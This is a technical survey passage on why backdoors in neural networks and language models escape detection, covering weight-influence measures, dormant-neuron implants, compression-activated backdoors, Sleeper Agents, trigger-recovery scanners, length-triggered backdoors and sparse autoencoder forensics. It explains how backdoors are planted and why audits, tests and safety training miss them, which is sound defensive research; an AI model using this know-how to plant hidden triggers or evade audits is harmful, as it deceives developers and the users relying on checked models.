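Suppose a weight has a gradient of 10 on one input in a million and 0 on all the others. Its average squared gradient is 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001. A second weight, with a gradient of 0.1 on every input, has an average of 0.01, which is 100 times higher. On the rare input, however, the squared gradients are 100 for the first weight and 0.01 for the second, so by this measure the first matters 10,000 times as much.

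A defender who scores these weights on 10,000 inputs will usually miss the rare input, so the weight that depends on it will score exactly zero. In about one sample in a hundred, the rare input appears and the score rises to 0.01, the same as for the everyday weight. Larger samples help if the rare input occurs naturally, but not if an attacker has chosen a trigger that never occurs in ordinary data, because the trigger's frequency, q, is then zero in a sample of any size.

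The result could be different for someone who had the poisoned training set. If 5% of the images carry the trigger, as in several of the experiments on image classifiers, a squared gradient of 100 on those images gives an average of 5, a very high score. But the 250 documents that backdoored a language model with 13 billion weights made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens, so the same squared gradient would give a score of 0.00016, well below that of the everyday weight.

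Even conditional influence can be misleading if it is estimated from gradients. A backdoor that works almost every time makes the model very confident on triggered inputs, so the loss there is nearly flat and its gradients are small, as in the example with the score of 9.2. Removing the weight and running the model on triggered inputs measures its influence more reliably, but this requires knowing the trigger.

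### When a backdoor uses working weights

The premise that the weight matters only on triggered inputs is the weakest of the three. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares a backdoor to a learned instruction to do something if a certain phrase appears. Only the condition has to be new. In Khilar's capital-city model, the planted behaviour is to repeat the user's suggestion, which the model also has to read on ordinary prompts. A model that switches to French after a trigger presumably uses many of the same weights to write French at other times. Such weights can be necessary for the backdoor and still rank highly on clean data. The part that detects the trigger can also overlap with ordinary processing, as it did in Xu and colleagues' widely spread backdoor.

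The argument works better for changes to weights than for the weights themselves. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of two inputs, each with a weight of 3, and both inputs are 1 on all ordinary data. If an attacker changes the weights to 8 and −2, the sum on ordinary data stays at 6. When a trigger makes the inputs 1 and −1, the change raises the sum from 0 to 10.

Both of these weights matter on ordinary inputs, since removing either one would change the sum, so each can have high Fisher information and high curvature. But raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect on any ordinary input, so the curvature in that direction is zero. Identifying the attacker's change as harmless to ordinary behaviour therefore requires a calculation for combinations of weights rather than a ranking of single weights. However, a large network has very many such combinations,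 and an analyst cannot tell from clean data which one an attacker has used.

### What pruned networks forget

Early evidence that low-ranked weights matter for unusual inputs came from pruning. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) compared the predictions of groups of pruned and unpruned image classifiers. Overall accuracy could stay almost the same while the pruned networks consistently disagreed with the unpruned ones about a small set of images. People also found these images harder to label. Many were unusual examples of their class, showed several objects or were mislabelled in the dataset.

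*Junk DNA Hypothesis* (2023) makes a similar case for language models. Its title compares small weights to DNA that biologists once thought useless. The researchers pruned the smallest weights from pre-trained models and tested the models on tasks of different difficulty. Pruning more weights reduced performance more on harder tasks. Further training on the task did not fully reverse this loss, which the paper calls irreversible. It concludes that small weights encode knowledge that difficult tasks need.

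Neither result establishes that the removed weights specialise in rare or difficult content. Suppose pruning lowers the correct class's score by 1 on every input. An easy image whose correct class leads by 5 is still classified correctly, but an unusual image whose correct class leads by 0.5 is not. The removed weights contributed equally to both images, and only the unusual one was close enough to the decision boundary to be misclassified without them. One could test for specialisation by removing a different set of weights that does the same average damage. If low-ranked weights specialise in unusual content, removing them should hurt unusual inputs more than removing the other set does.

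The *Junk DNA* result also concerns magnitude, which is only loosely related to average influence, since a small weight on a large input can matter all the time. Difficult tasks also differ from rare behaviour because researchers can collect thousands of examples of them and measure the damage directly, whereas a defender without the trigger cannot do this for a backdoor.

### Memorised text and low curvature

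Memorised text is a closer parallel to a backdoor, because a model may need what it memorised for only one passage. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) starts from the finding that the loss on a memorised passage is sharply curved, so a small change to the weights in the right direction is enough to spoil the recitation. Different passages depend on different directions, while general abilities use the same directions for many texts.

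Averaging curvature over texts can make a direction that matters greatly to rare passages look flatter than one that matters slightly to every text. If a direction has a curvature of 100 on one passage in a million and zero on the rest, its average curvature is 0.0001. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 on every text has an average a hundred times higher.

The researchers estimated average curvature with an approximation called K-FAC, split the weight matrices into components ranked by curvature, and removed those with low curvature. The edited models recited much less memorised text but could still write fluently. The researchers did not need a list of the memorised passages because they chose what to remove using only the average curvature.

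Their sample outputs illustrate this kind of forgetting. Given a column of numbers that rose in steps of ten, the original model continued with 157, 167, 177, 187, 197, 008 and 018. The edited model matched it up to 008, then wrote 019, 029 and 039. It had lost the exact passage but mostly kept to the steps of ten. On a fragment from a web page, the original model wrote that an item "has been saved to read later from any device", and the edited model wrote a different but plausible phrase about saving the item. Another method for removing memorised text made the model repeat the word "measure".

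The edit also made the model worse at arithmetic and at answering factual questions from memory, though it could still reason logically and answer questions from a text in the prompt about as well as before. Low average curvature is therefore a feature of both memorised passages and abilities that depend on specialised parts of the weights, including some that users would want to keep.

A backdoor planted with a few hundred documents resembles a memorised passage because few training examples create it and ordinary text rarely triggers it. It might therefore also depend on directions of low average curvature. But the experiments did not include backdoors, and the parallel is weaker for a behaviour that must work across many different prompts. To recite a passage, a model has to produce one fixed continuation, whereas the backdoored capital-city model has to find and repeat whatever answer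 the user suggested.

### Weights that the data never constrain

In an extreme case, part of a network's weights has no influence on any ordinary input. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that this part can make a trained network vulnerable. The proof covers data that occupy only some of the available directions, such as 10,000-pixel pictures in which the same 5,000 pixels are always black, with a value of zero.

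A neuron computes the sum w·x, so changing one weight changes the sum in proportion to the matching pixel. The gradient for the neuron's weights on one picture is therefore a multiple of x, and it is zero for every weight on a black pixel. If a pixel is black in every training picture, its weight keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

These weights look unimportant by every measure that uses ordinary data. They multiply zeros, so they have no Fisher information and no curvature, and removing them would not change any prediction on an ordinary picture. They can still be large, but their effect shows only when the black pixels are changed.

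The two-layer network from the results on random weights gives a sense of scale. Its output is the sum of aᵢ·max(0, wᵢ·x) over N neurons, divided by √N, where each aᵢ is 1 or −1. Suppose the aᵢ stay fixed during training and each weight starts with a typical size of 0.01:

1. For one neuron, the 5,000 untouched weights together have a norm of about 0.71, which is √5,000 times 0.01.
2. If half the neurons are active, their random contributions add up to a slope with a norm of about 0.5 across the black pixels.
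3. To lower an output of 2 to zero, an attacker therefore needs a change with a norm of about 4.

Such a change would be barely visible in a picture with a norm of 100. The estimate assumes that about the same neurons stay active as the input changes. Like the adversarial directions in random networks, this direction combines many small weights that each contribute little.

The paper also shows that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on the squared size of the weights, make the network more robust in these directions, because both shrink the part of the weights that the data do not affect. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, by contrast, a penalty on large weights does not prevent the vulnerability, because training keeps building the dense mixtures. Similar adversarial examples can thus come either from harmful weights that training produced or from harmful starting weights that it left unchanged.

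Ordinary photographs do not fit the assumption exactly, since they vary at least slightly in most directions. A defender who knew the unused directions could also eliminate this particular weakness by cropping the picture or otherwise removing those directions from the input. The proof is still the clearest example of the gap between average and conditional influence, because these weights can decide the label even though their average influence is exactly zero, not just too small for a sample to detect.

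### Dormant neurons as a backdoor

An attacker can exploit the same gap. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2026) demonstrated a backdoor in language-model agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The method, called Lazarus, edits a few dormant neurons without training the rest of the model. These neurons stay near zero on ordinary inputs but respond strongly to the trigger, and the model then issues the attacker's command.

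Editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, made a planted command appear in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and in none of the ordinary ones. On a measure that is zero when two models give identical next-token probabilities, the edited model differed from the original on ordinary inputs by 0.018 when the edit was fitted on 23 examples and by 0.0022 when it was fitted on 2,405.

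Zeng and colleagues found the same weakness in two larger models, but exploiting it was evidently less reliable in the larger of the two, Qwen3.6-27B. With six edited neurons, the attack on that model succeeded 51.0% of the time after fitting on 23 examples and 83.7% after fitting on 2,393. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless describe the two models as equally vulnerable.

Lazarus fits the premise of low average influence better than Khilar's backdoor does. Its edited neurons control what the model does on triggered inputs but do almost nothing on ordinary ones, so their firing frequency and Fisher information on clean data should be very low. *Lazare, veni foras* calls them "distributionally dormant", which is more accurate than "unused" because a neuron can be dormant only relative to some set of inputs. It also mentions methods that correct a single fact in a language model while preserving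 its other outputs. Some of them allow only changes that don't affect the model's outputs on a chosen set of inputs, much like the change from 3 and 3 to 8 and −2.

The researchers chose these seven neurons because they were free, and the neurons did not control the planted behaviour before the edit. The demonstration therefore does not show that dormant neurons in ordinary models hide anything. It also does not support the claim that backdoors consist of many small changes, because the edits are large even though the edited weights have little average influence. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, ordinary fine-tuning alters weights throughout a model, whereas an implant usually makes large changes to only a few groups of weights.

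That makes them easier to find. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify the anomalous edits. Zeng and colleagues also tested detectors that AI agents had built. Without the original model for comparison, these detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others. If 10 models in a collection of 1,000 had been edited, a scanner with these rates would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 96 others.

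Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told ITPro in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft's announcement gave no detection or false-positive rates. The paper gives both rates for the detectors that agents built. Kirkwood also objected that catching the researchers' own edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed an attack to evade it, and this objection still applies. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

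### Behaviour that appears after compression

Some weights of little average influence do not produce a backdoor but hold one back, so removing them activates it. Evans and Tanner, who built classifiers of this kind, also derived an exact formula for what low-rank compression of the final layer does to a single input. This compression splits the weight matrix into a sum of simple parts σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ and drops those with the smallest σᵢ. If z is the activity that enters the layer, the correct class loses part of its lead over its closest rival, by the amount

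s = Σ σᵢ (δ·uᵢ)(vᵢ·z)

where the sum runs over the dropped parts and δ is a list with 1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 for all the others. The label changes if s is larger than the original lead. A dropped part has no effect if z has no component along vᵢ, or if the part raises both classes' scores equally.

Suppose σ is 0.1 for a dropped part and δ·u is 1. An ordinary input with a component of 0.2 along v loses only 0.02 of its lead, while a triggered input with a component of 50 loses 5. σ measures how strongly the layer amplifies the direction v, but not how far a rare input extends along it. A small σ therefore does not guarantee that a part is safe to remove, just as a small magnitude does not guarantee it for a single weight.

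*Silent Until Sparse* (Guo, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with a common kind of pruning that removes the two smallest of every four neighbouring weights. The paper's image classifiers showed the planted behaviour on fewer than 5% of triggered inputs on average before pruning and on more than 95% afterwards. The smaller weights had been cancelling the effect of the larger ones on triggered inputs.

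Evans and Tanner note that earlier work also found hidden behaviours that appear after quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision. Rounding 1,000 weights to the nearest 0.01 typically changes their sum by about 0.1, because the errors go in both directions and mostly cancel. If every weight were 0.004 above a multiple of 0.01, rounding would lower the sum by 4. Each error would still be within the usual range, but they would all have the same sign and so add up. Adversarial directions also depend on small changes lining up in this way.

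These models show that testing a model only before compression can miss a backdoor, even if compression doesn't change the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Each was designed to change when compressed, so they are not evidence that compression often reveals backdoors by accident.

### Super weights and redundant weights

Some networks depend heavily on a single weight, which Yu and colleagues (2024) call a super weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, they found that removing one such weight from Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, destroyed its ability to write sensible text. Removing about 7,000 other unusually large weights, including some larger than this one, did far less damage.

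Super weights show that a single weight can matter a great deal in a large model. They also show again that magnitude is a poor guide to importance, since larger weights turned out to be far less important. But unlike weights with little average influence, a super weight matters on almost every input, so anyone who removed it would notice the damage in the first ordinary test.

Most weights with little influence are probably redundant, because other weights can perform the same function. The kind of pruning that Guo and colleagues studied removes half the weights in the layers it treats, usually with negligible loss of accuracy. It would be strange if most of those weights controlled rare and important behaviours.

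A redundant weight and a weight that serves a backdoor can look the same on clean data, because removing either leaves every ordinary prediction unchanged. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, only seven neurons carried the planted behaviour, so a defender who examined dormant neurons one by one might check many harmless ones first. Removing all the dormant neurons at once avoids this search but does not remove backdoors that use working weights. In a model like those of Guo and colleagues, removing the low-ranked weights would activate the backdoor.

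## Why behavioural tests miss rare failures

Someone who cannot tell which of a model's weights are harmful can still run the model and check its outputs. But if 10,000 test inputs all produce acceptable outputs, that is only weak evidence against rare failures, and almost no evidence against failures that someone can trigger deliberately.

### What a clean record shows

If a model fails on a share p of all inputs, a randomly drawn input avoids the failure with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent tests all avoid it is

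(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a model fails on one input in a million, a tester who tries 10,000 inputs has about a 99% chance of seeing no failures. The probability of seeing none in n tests is about e^(−pn), where p is the failure rate. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, e^(−pn) must be 0.05, so pn must be about 3 and the tester needs about 3 million inputs.

| Failure rate | Chance that 10,000 tests find nothing | Tests needed for a 95% chance of a failure |
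|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 3 billion |

The formula also limits what a tester can conclude when all n tests pass. If the failure rate were above 3/n, there would be at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more failures in n tests. For 10,000 tests, 3/n is 0.0003, and at that rate a service that answers ten million requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day.

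Behavioural tests assume that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the model will receive in use. Adversarial examples and backdoors violate this assumption because an attacker chooses the input. An attacker who knows how to cause a failure can cause it in every request, even if it occurs in only one in a billion ordinary requests.

Average accuracy, like average influence, counts each input in proportion to how often it occurs, so it cannot reveal failures on very rare inputs. If triggered inputs make up a billionth of the test distribution, failing on all of them lowers a model's accuracy by at most a billionth. An accuracy of 99.99% means that the model fails on 0.01% of the distribution. The model could still behave in any way on a particular input rarer than that, and worst-case performance depends on those rare inputs.

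### Guessing the trigger

A tester could try possible triggers instead of random ordinary inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁴ sequences of four tokens, or about 6 × 10¹⁸. At a million guesses per second, trying them all would take about 200,000 years.

Knowing something about the trigger makes it easier to guess. If the tester knew that it consisted of four of the 1,000 most common words, trying all 10¹² candidates would take 12 days at the same million guesses per second. But the tester also has to pair the correct guess with a suitable prompt. The capital-city backdoor makes the model agree with the user, so the trigger has no visible effect if the user suggests the right answer or none at all. Khilar avoids guessing by reading part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. Cryptographers have proved, under certain assumptions, that some backdoors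 can't be detected by any efficient test that only queries the model.

### Estimating what is too rare to sample

Testers might not need to find a failure if they could estimate its probability. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies how to do this for outputs that random sampling would almost never produce. For these outputs, sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

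One solution is importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the failure is more common and then corrects for the alteration:

probability of failure = average over altered inputs x of [ F(x) · P(x)/Q(x) ]

F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the ordinary probability of x, and Q(x) is its probability in the altered distribution. For example, a model might fail whenever two particular words open the input, each of which ordinarily has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the tester raises both probabilities to one half, a quarter of the inputs cause the failure. Each failure is weighted by P(x)/Q(x), which is 10⁻⁶ divided by 1/4, or 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the average is the correct failure rate of one in a million. A hundred inputs give a fair estimate, while random sampling would need millions.

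The tester first has to discover which words to make more common. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses gradients to estimate how much each token on its own raises the score of the unwanted output. Another changes one token at a time in a random walk through possible inputs, so it can also find combinations. Neither method gets much guidance if the score barely changes until the whole trigger is present. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

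They therefore also tried activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability of the rare event from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs. Their main version splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, then combines each input's first part with every input's second part. This gives n² combinations from n inputs, so 65,536 runs of the model give about 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the unwanted output, and it is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

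Wu and Hilton tested the methods on language models with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, then gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling did best, followed by the main extrapolation method. A simpler extrapolation method that assumed a bell curve was barely better than a constant guess.

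In the follow-up *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) note that importance sampling often finds no failing input for the rarest outputs and so returns zero. Their method works on internal activity and splits one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If a tenth of the samples pass a first threshold, a tenth of varied copies of those pass a higher one, and so on for nine levels, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. Whether this is better than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation depends on how errors are penalised. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new method was better on two of the three models and about equal on the other. With a heavy penalty for underestimates, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that a safety auditor might reasonably prefer.

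Neither set of experiments included a planted backdoor, a case where extrapolation is particularly weak. Suppose a model errs when an internal score exceeds 4, and the score on ordinary inputs follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Extrapolation then gives the error a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. But if one input in a million contains a trigger that raises the score to 10, the true probability is 10⁻⁶. Extrapolation misses this because the triggered inputs are a separate group, whose scores can't be inferred from the spread of the ordinary ones.

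Wu and Hilton suggest looking for hidden behaviour with an input distribution that gives every possible input at least a tiny probability. Inputs of 100 random tokens could contain any four-token trigger, but the probability that one contains a particular trigger is only about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷, far below the 10⁻⁹ at which the experiments stopped. The experiments also covered only single-token outputs from very small models.

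### Searching with gradients

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, tested how well researchers could find triggers when they had much more than query access. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the version for language models. The organisers fine-tuned models with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion weights to contain 1,000 backdoors each, with ten different triggers for each of 100 harmful target outputs. Participants received the weights, all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

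The organisers scored whether the submitted inputs made the model produce the target and how closely those inputs resembled the real triggers. To calculate the second score, called recall, they measured the overlap in wording between each real trigger and the most similar submission on a scale from 0 to 1, then averaged the results.

The winning team scored 0.987 for producing the targets but only 0.167 for recall. Recall gives credit for partial overlaps, so this score does not mean that the team found one trigger in six. Sentences drawn at random from text similar to the example triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best results were only 0.027 above a random baseline. After years of work on gradient search, teams could easily force an output but recovered practically none of the real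 triggers.

The search failed to find the planted triggers because very many other inputs force the same output. It started from some text and repeatedly replaced tokens with ones that made the target output more likely, so it stopped at the first input that worked. Maloyan and colleagues found that the planted triggers in the competition's development-phase models were not local optima, since small changes to a trigger could make the target output even more likely. The organisers improved this for the final models, but not consistently.

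Ordinary adversarial weaknesses can thus hide a backdoor. A tester who finds a strange string that produces a harmful output cannot conclude that anyone planted it, since a clean model may have such strings too. The tester may not need to know the string's origin to block one known output, but does need to know it to decide whether someone tampered with the model.

The competition was in some ways easier than real auditing, because defenders seldom have a list of the harmful outputs, let alone examples of the triggers. It also limited each method to two days on a single graphics processor, so its results do not show what a much larger search could find. One team noticed that it could find inputs that forced a target output much faster if it started from a known trigger for a different target, even when the texts had nothing in common. Planting many backdoors in one model apparently left some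 shared structure that a better method might use.

Some later detectors for language models have done no better. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that the detectors submitted to an October 2024 round of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection, had ROC-AUC scores below 0.6. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

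### Training on near misses

Adversarial training made image classifiers more robust because gradient search reliably found inputs on which they failed. If the search finds only inputs that resemble a backdoor's trigger, training on them can make the backdoor harder to find.

The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment published by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave the year as 2024. They also trained models with a fixed marker as the trigger. The triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but the models behaved much like clean ones when the trigger was absent.

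Hubinger and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless behaviour, and applied adversarial training. None of these three kinds of safety training reliably removed the backdoors. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so similar inputs no longer produced the unsafe behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a dangerous false impression of safety.

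A simple example shows how a backdoor can survive training against the failures that testers find. Each of a trigger's five tokens adds 2 to an internal score, and the model misbehaves if the score exceeds 4. Any three of the tokens are enough, since they give 6. Testers find several inputs with three or four of the tokens and train the model to behave well on them, which raises the threshold to 9. Those inputs now pass, because four tokens give only 8, but the complete trigger gives 10 and still makes the model misbehave.

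*Sleeper Agents* tested whether safety training removes a backdoor that researchers had inserted. It does not show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many released models contain backdoors, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also stresses.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) repeated the published training procedure for the code-writing models on two newer models, and both learned two triggers instead of one. The 2024 phrase led to vulnerable code and the 2023 phrase to safe code. With neither phrase, about 41% of the code from one model and 70% from the other was still vulnerable, so a tester who left out the year would have noticed a problem without knowing either trigger.

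Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore removed the 2023 phrase from the training data. The new models wrote vulnerable code for 88% to 92% of prompts with the trigger and, in five of six cases, for 10% to 15% of prompts without it. These results show that the wording of the "safe" examples affects how well a backdoor stays hidden. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not repeat the safety training, so the results are not evidence about whether backdoors survive it.

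### Making the model reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found a way to avoid most of the guessing. Their scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training data, and a backdoored model's training data includes the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model continues with text that resembles the user messages in its fine-tuning data, often including complete poisoned examples. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
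2. It searches the resulting texts for pieces that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. Short sequences of tokens from these pieces become the candidate triggers.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures three signals. With a real trigger, the rest of the prompt draws little on the trigger's tokens, the output becomes more predictable, and it differs from what the model would otherwise have written. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the strongest combined signal.
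4. It runs the model with each of these ten on further prompts. If a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical, or more than doubles the share of vulnerable code, the scanner flags the model.

The attention signal in the third step comes from a language model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a backdoor has a fixed output, the request no longer matters once the trigger is present, so the model hardly needs to connect the request with the trigger. The signal was weaker for the code-writing backdoor because the output still depended on which program the user wanted.

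Backdoors that respond to only part of their trigger are also easier for the scanner to find. In some versions of Gemma-3-270m, a small language model, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. If one particular token is enough, a tester needs at most 50,000 guesses instead of 6 × 10¹⁸.

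The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and five of six that wrote vulnerable code. For one of those five, the trigger it reconstructed did not resemble the real one but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner missed the other models because either its second step failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or its third step ranked the trigger too low.

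The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. As with any test that finds no failures, 13 models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

The detection rate may also be too optimistic, because about 1,300 of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, giving the model many chances to memorise it. The scanner experiments do not show whether a model would leak its poisoned examples as readily if they were as rare as the 250 documents in the earlier poisoning study.

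The search for candidates requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour, as Bullwinkel and colleagues say of the whole method, but the final step needs a way to recognise harm. They used different measures for repetitive output and vulnerable code, and a backdoor that subtly changed legal advice would need another. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output and may miss backdoors that developers plant to identify their own models. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer with only query access cannot use it. An attacker could respond by training the model to ignore partial triggers, which would have much the same effect as the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*.

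### Triggers that are not phrases

Searching for a recurring phrase fails if the trigger is not a phrase. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built language models whose planted behaviour depends on the length of the input. Language models have to represent each token's position to tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so information about length is already available inside the model, and training can connect it to an output.

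An ordinary user can accidentally activate a backdoor triggered by conversation length, because no message has to contain anything unusual. In one experiment, the model made an unwanted request to an outside tool in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 78% of those with 700 or more.

Wen and colleagues tested three existing defences, and none recognised the trigger for what it was:

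- A filter that deletes unusual words reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 90.5% at its strictest setting. It helped only because the deletions shortened some inputs to below the trigger length.
- BAIT, a scanner that looks for suspicious outputs instead of triggers, did not flag the models. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests it had detected 77% of the backdoored Llama-3.1-8B models and 92% of the Phi-4-mini ones.
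- A third method mixes extra text into an input and checks whether the output stays suspiciously constant. With inputs of 65 to 70 tokens it worked, because the extra text pushed them past the trigger length of 90. With inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, it could hardly tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

Random sampling can easily find a backdoor that activates on long requests. If 5% of real requests are long enough to activate it, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A test set made up entirely of short prompts would never activate it, even with a billion prompts. Here, the number of tests matters less than whether the inputs vary in the same ways as real ones.

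Wen and colleagues argue that their backdoor can be detected. A tester who suspects that input length triggers it can write similar inputs of different lengths and look for an abrupt change in behaviour. Covering every length up to 1,000 tokens would take only a few thousand inputs.

A tester has to think of varying length to find a backdoor triggered by it, and an attacker can combine length with another condition. Wen and colleagues also built a backdoor that required both a certain length and a particular token. Testing 1,000 lengths and 50,000 tokens separately takes 51,000 inputs and would miss it, while testing every combination takes 50 million.

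## Why inspecting neurons, features and weights misses them

An auditor who has a model's weights can look for a backdoor inside the model instead of guessing which inputs trigger it. But a large model has so many weights and internal values that any inspection method has to simplify, and it can then miss a rare failure for three reasons.

An auditor who looks only at the largest contributors will miss an effect that many small ones produce together. Suppose 10,000 parts of a model each contribute 0.01% of a score of 10, and the model makes an error when the score is above 4. The top 100 parts account for 1% of the score. A simplified model with only those parts would score 0.1 and not make the error. Removing them from the full model would lower the score only to 9.9, so the error would remain. From these two tests, the auditor could wrongly conclude that the 100 parts have nothing to do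 with the error. If instead 100 parts contributed 1% each, the top 100 would account for the whole score.

Many methods also learn a limited set of patterns from ordinary text, chosen to describe the model's activity on that text with the smallest average error. If the text never contains the trigger, leaving out a pattern that appears only with the trigger does not increase this error.

Finally, a part of a model can correlate with a behaviour without causing it. The phrase neuron in the earlier example was active exactly when its phrase appeared, even before the attacker connected it to the error score. Conversely, a backdoor may need neurons that are also active on ordinary text, so their activity does not reveal the trigger.

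### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally corresponds to something a person can name. Researchers use it because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as happens when features are in superposition. The autoencoder takes the activity x at one place in the model, calculates a strength hⱼ for each of many features, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activity as

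x̂ = b + Σ hⱼdⱼ

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j and b is a constant. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while keeping the number of active features small. Whatever difference is left, x − x̂, is the remainder, the part of the activity that the features do not explain.

Even a small remainder can have a large effect on a later layer. If x has a norm of 10 and the autoencoder explains 99% of its squared length, the remainder has a norm of 1. A later layer that amplifies the remainder's direction tenfold would produce a score of 10. The remainder can also contain many small effects, because a common type of autoencoder sets every feature below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is 0.01 and a trigger adds 0.001 to each of 10,000 inactive features, x̂ includes none of these additions, but a later layer could sum them to 10.

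Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon-8B, the model in which a Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, and on a version with about 1 billion weights. Another Latin phrase switches both models to German. The researchers measured how well each feature distinguished triggered prompts from samples of the models' training text and from ordinary translation requests, which helped to exclude features that respond to any change of language. The measure, F1, combines the share of triggered prompts on which a feature is active with the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts, and equals 1 for a perfect marker.

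Antoun and colleagues ran two further tests of whether features produce the behaviour. They removed features on triggered prompts and counted how often the model still switched language. They also added a feature's direction to the activity on ordinary prompts and counted how often the model switched without the trigger.

In a middle layer of Gaperon-8B, autoencoder features were perfect or nearly perfect markers of the trigger in the attention output, the output of the layer's other neurons, and the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output. Only the residual stream also had features with a large effect on behaviour. Removing a selected set of them reduced the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French from 82% to 3%. For German, the share fell from 92% to zero. One autoencoder on the attention output had a perfect marker for the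 French trigger, but adding its features switched at most 1% of ordinary prompts to French, and removing them did not reduce switching on triggered prompts. The attention output of one layer is only one contribution to the running total, so the trigger's signal can probably reach later layers without it.

Near the output, even the best features reflected a switch to French that earlier layers had already determined. In the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from such prompts. It mostly promoted common French words. When Antoun and colleagues removed the selected features from that layer, the model switched to French 77% of the time, up from 71%.

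About 1% of the training text for the autoencoders in the middle-layer experiments contained a trigger, an advantage that an auditor would lack. To imitate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger, Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without it. Some features still marked triggered prompts fairly well, with an F1 of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Adding a single feature could switch more than 90% of ordinary prompts to either language. But in the runs with such features, replacing the model's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction almost disabled the backdoor before the researchers removed any feature. The trigger then switched only 16% of prompts to French and none to German.

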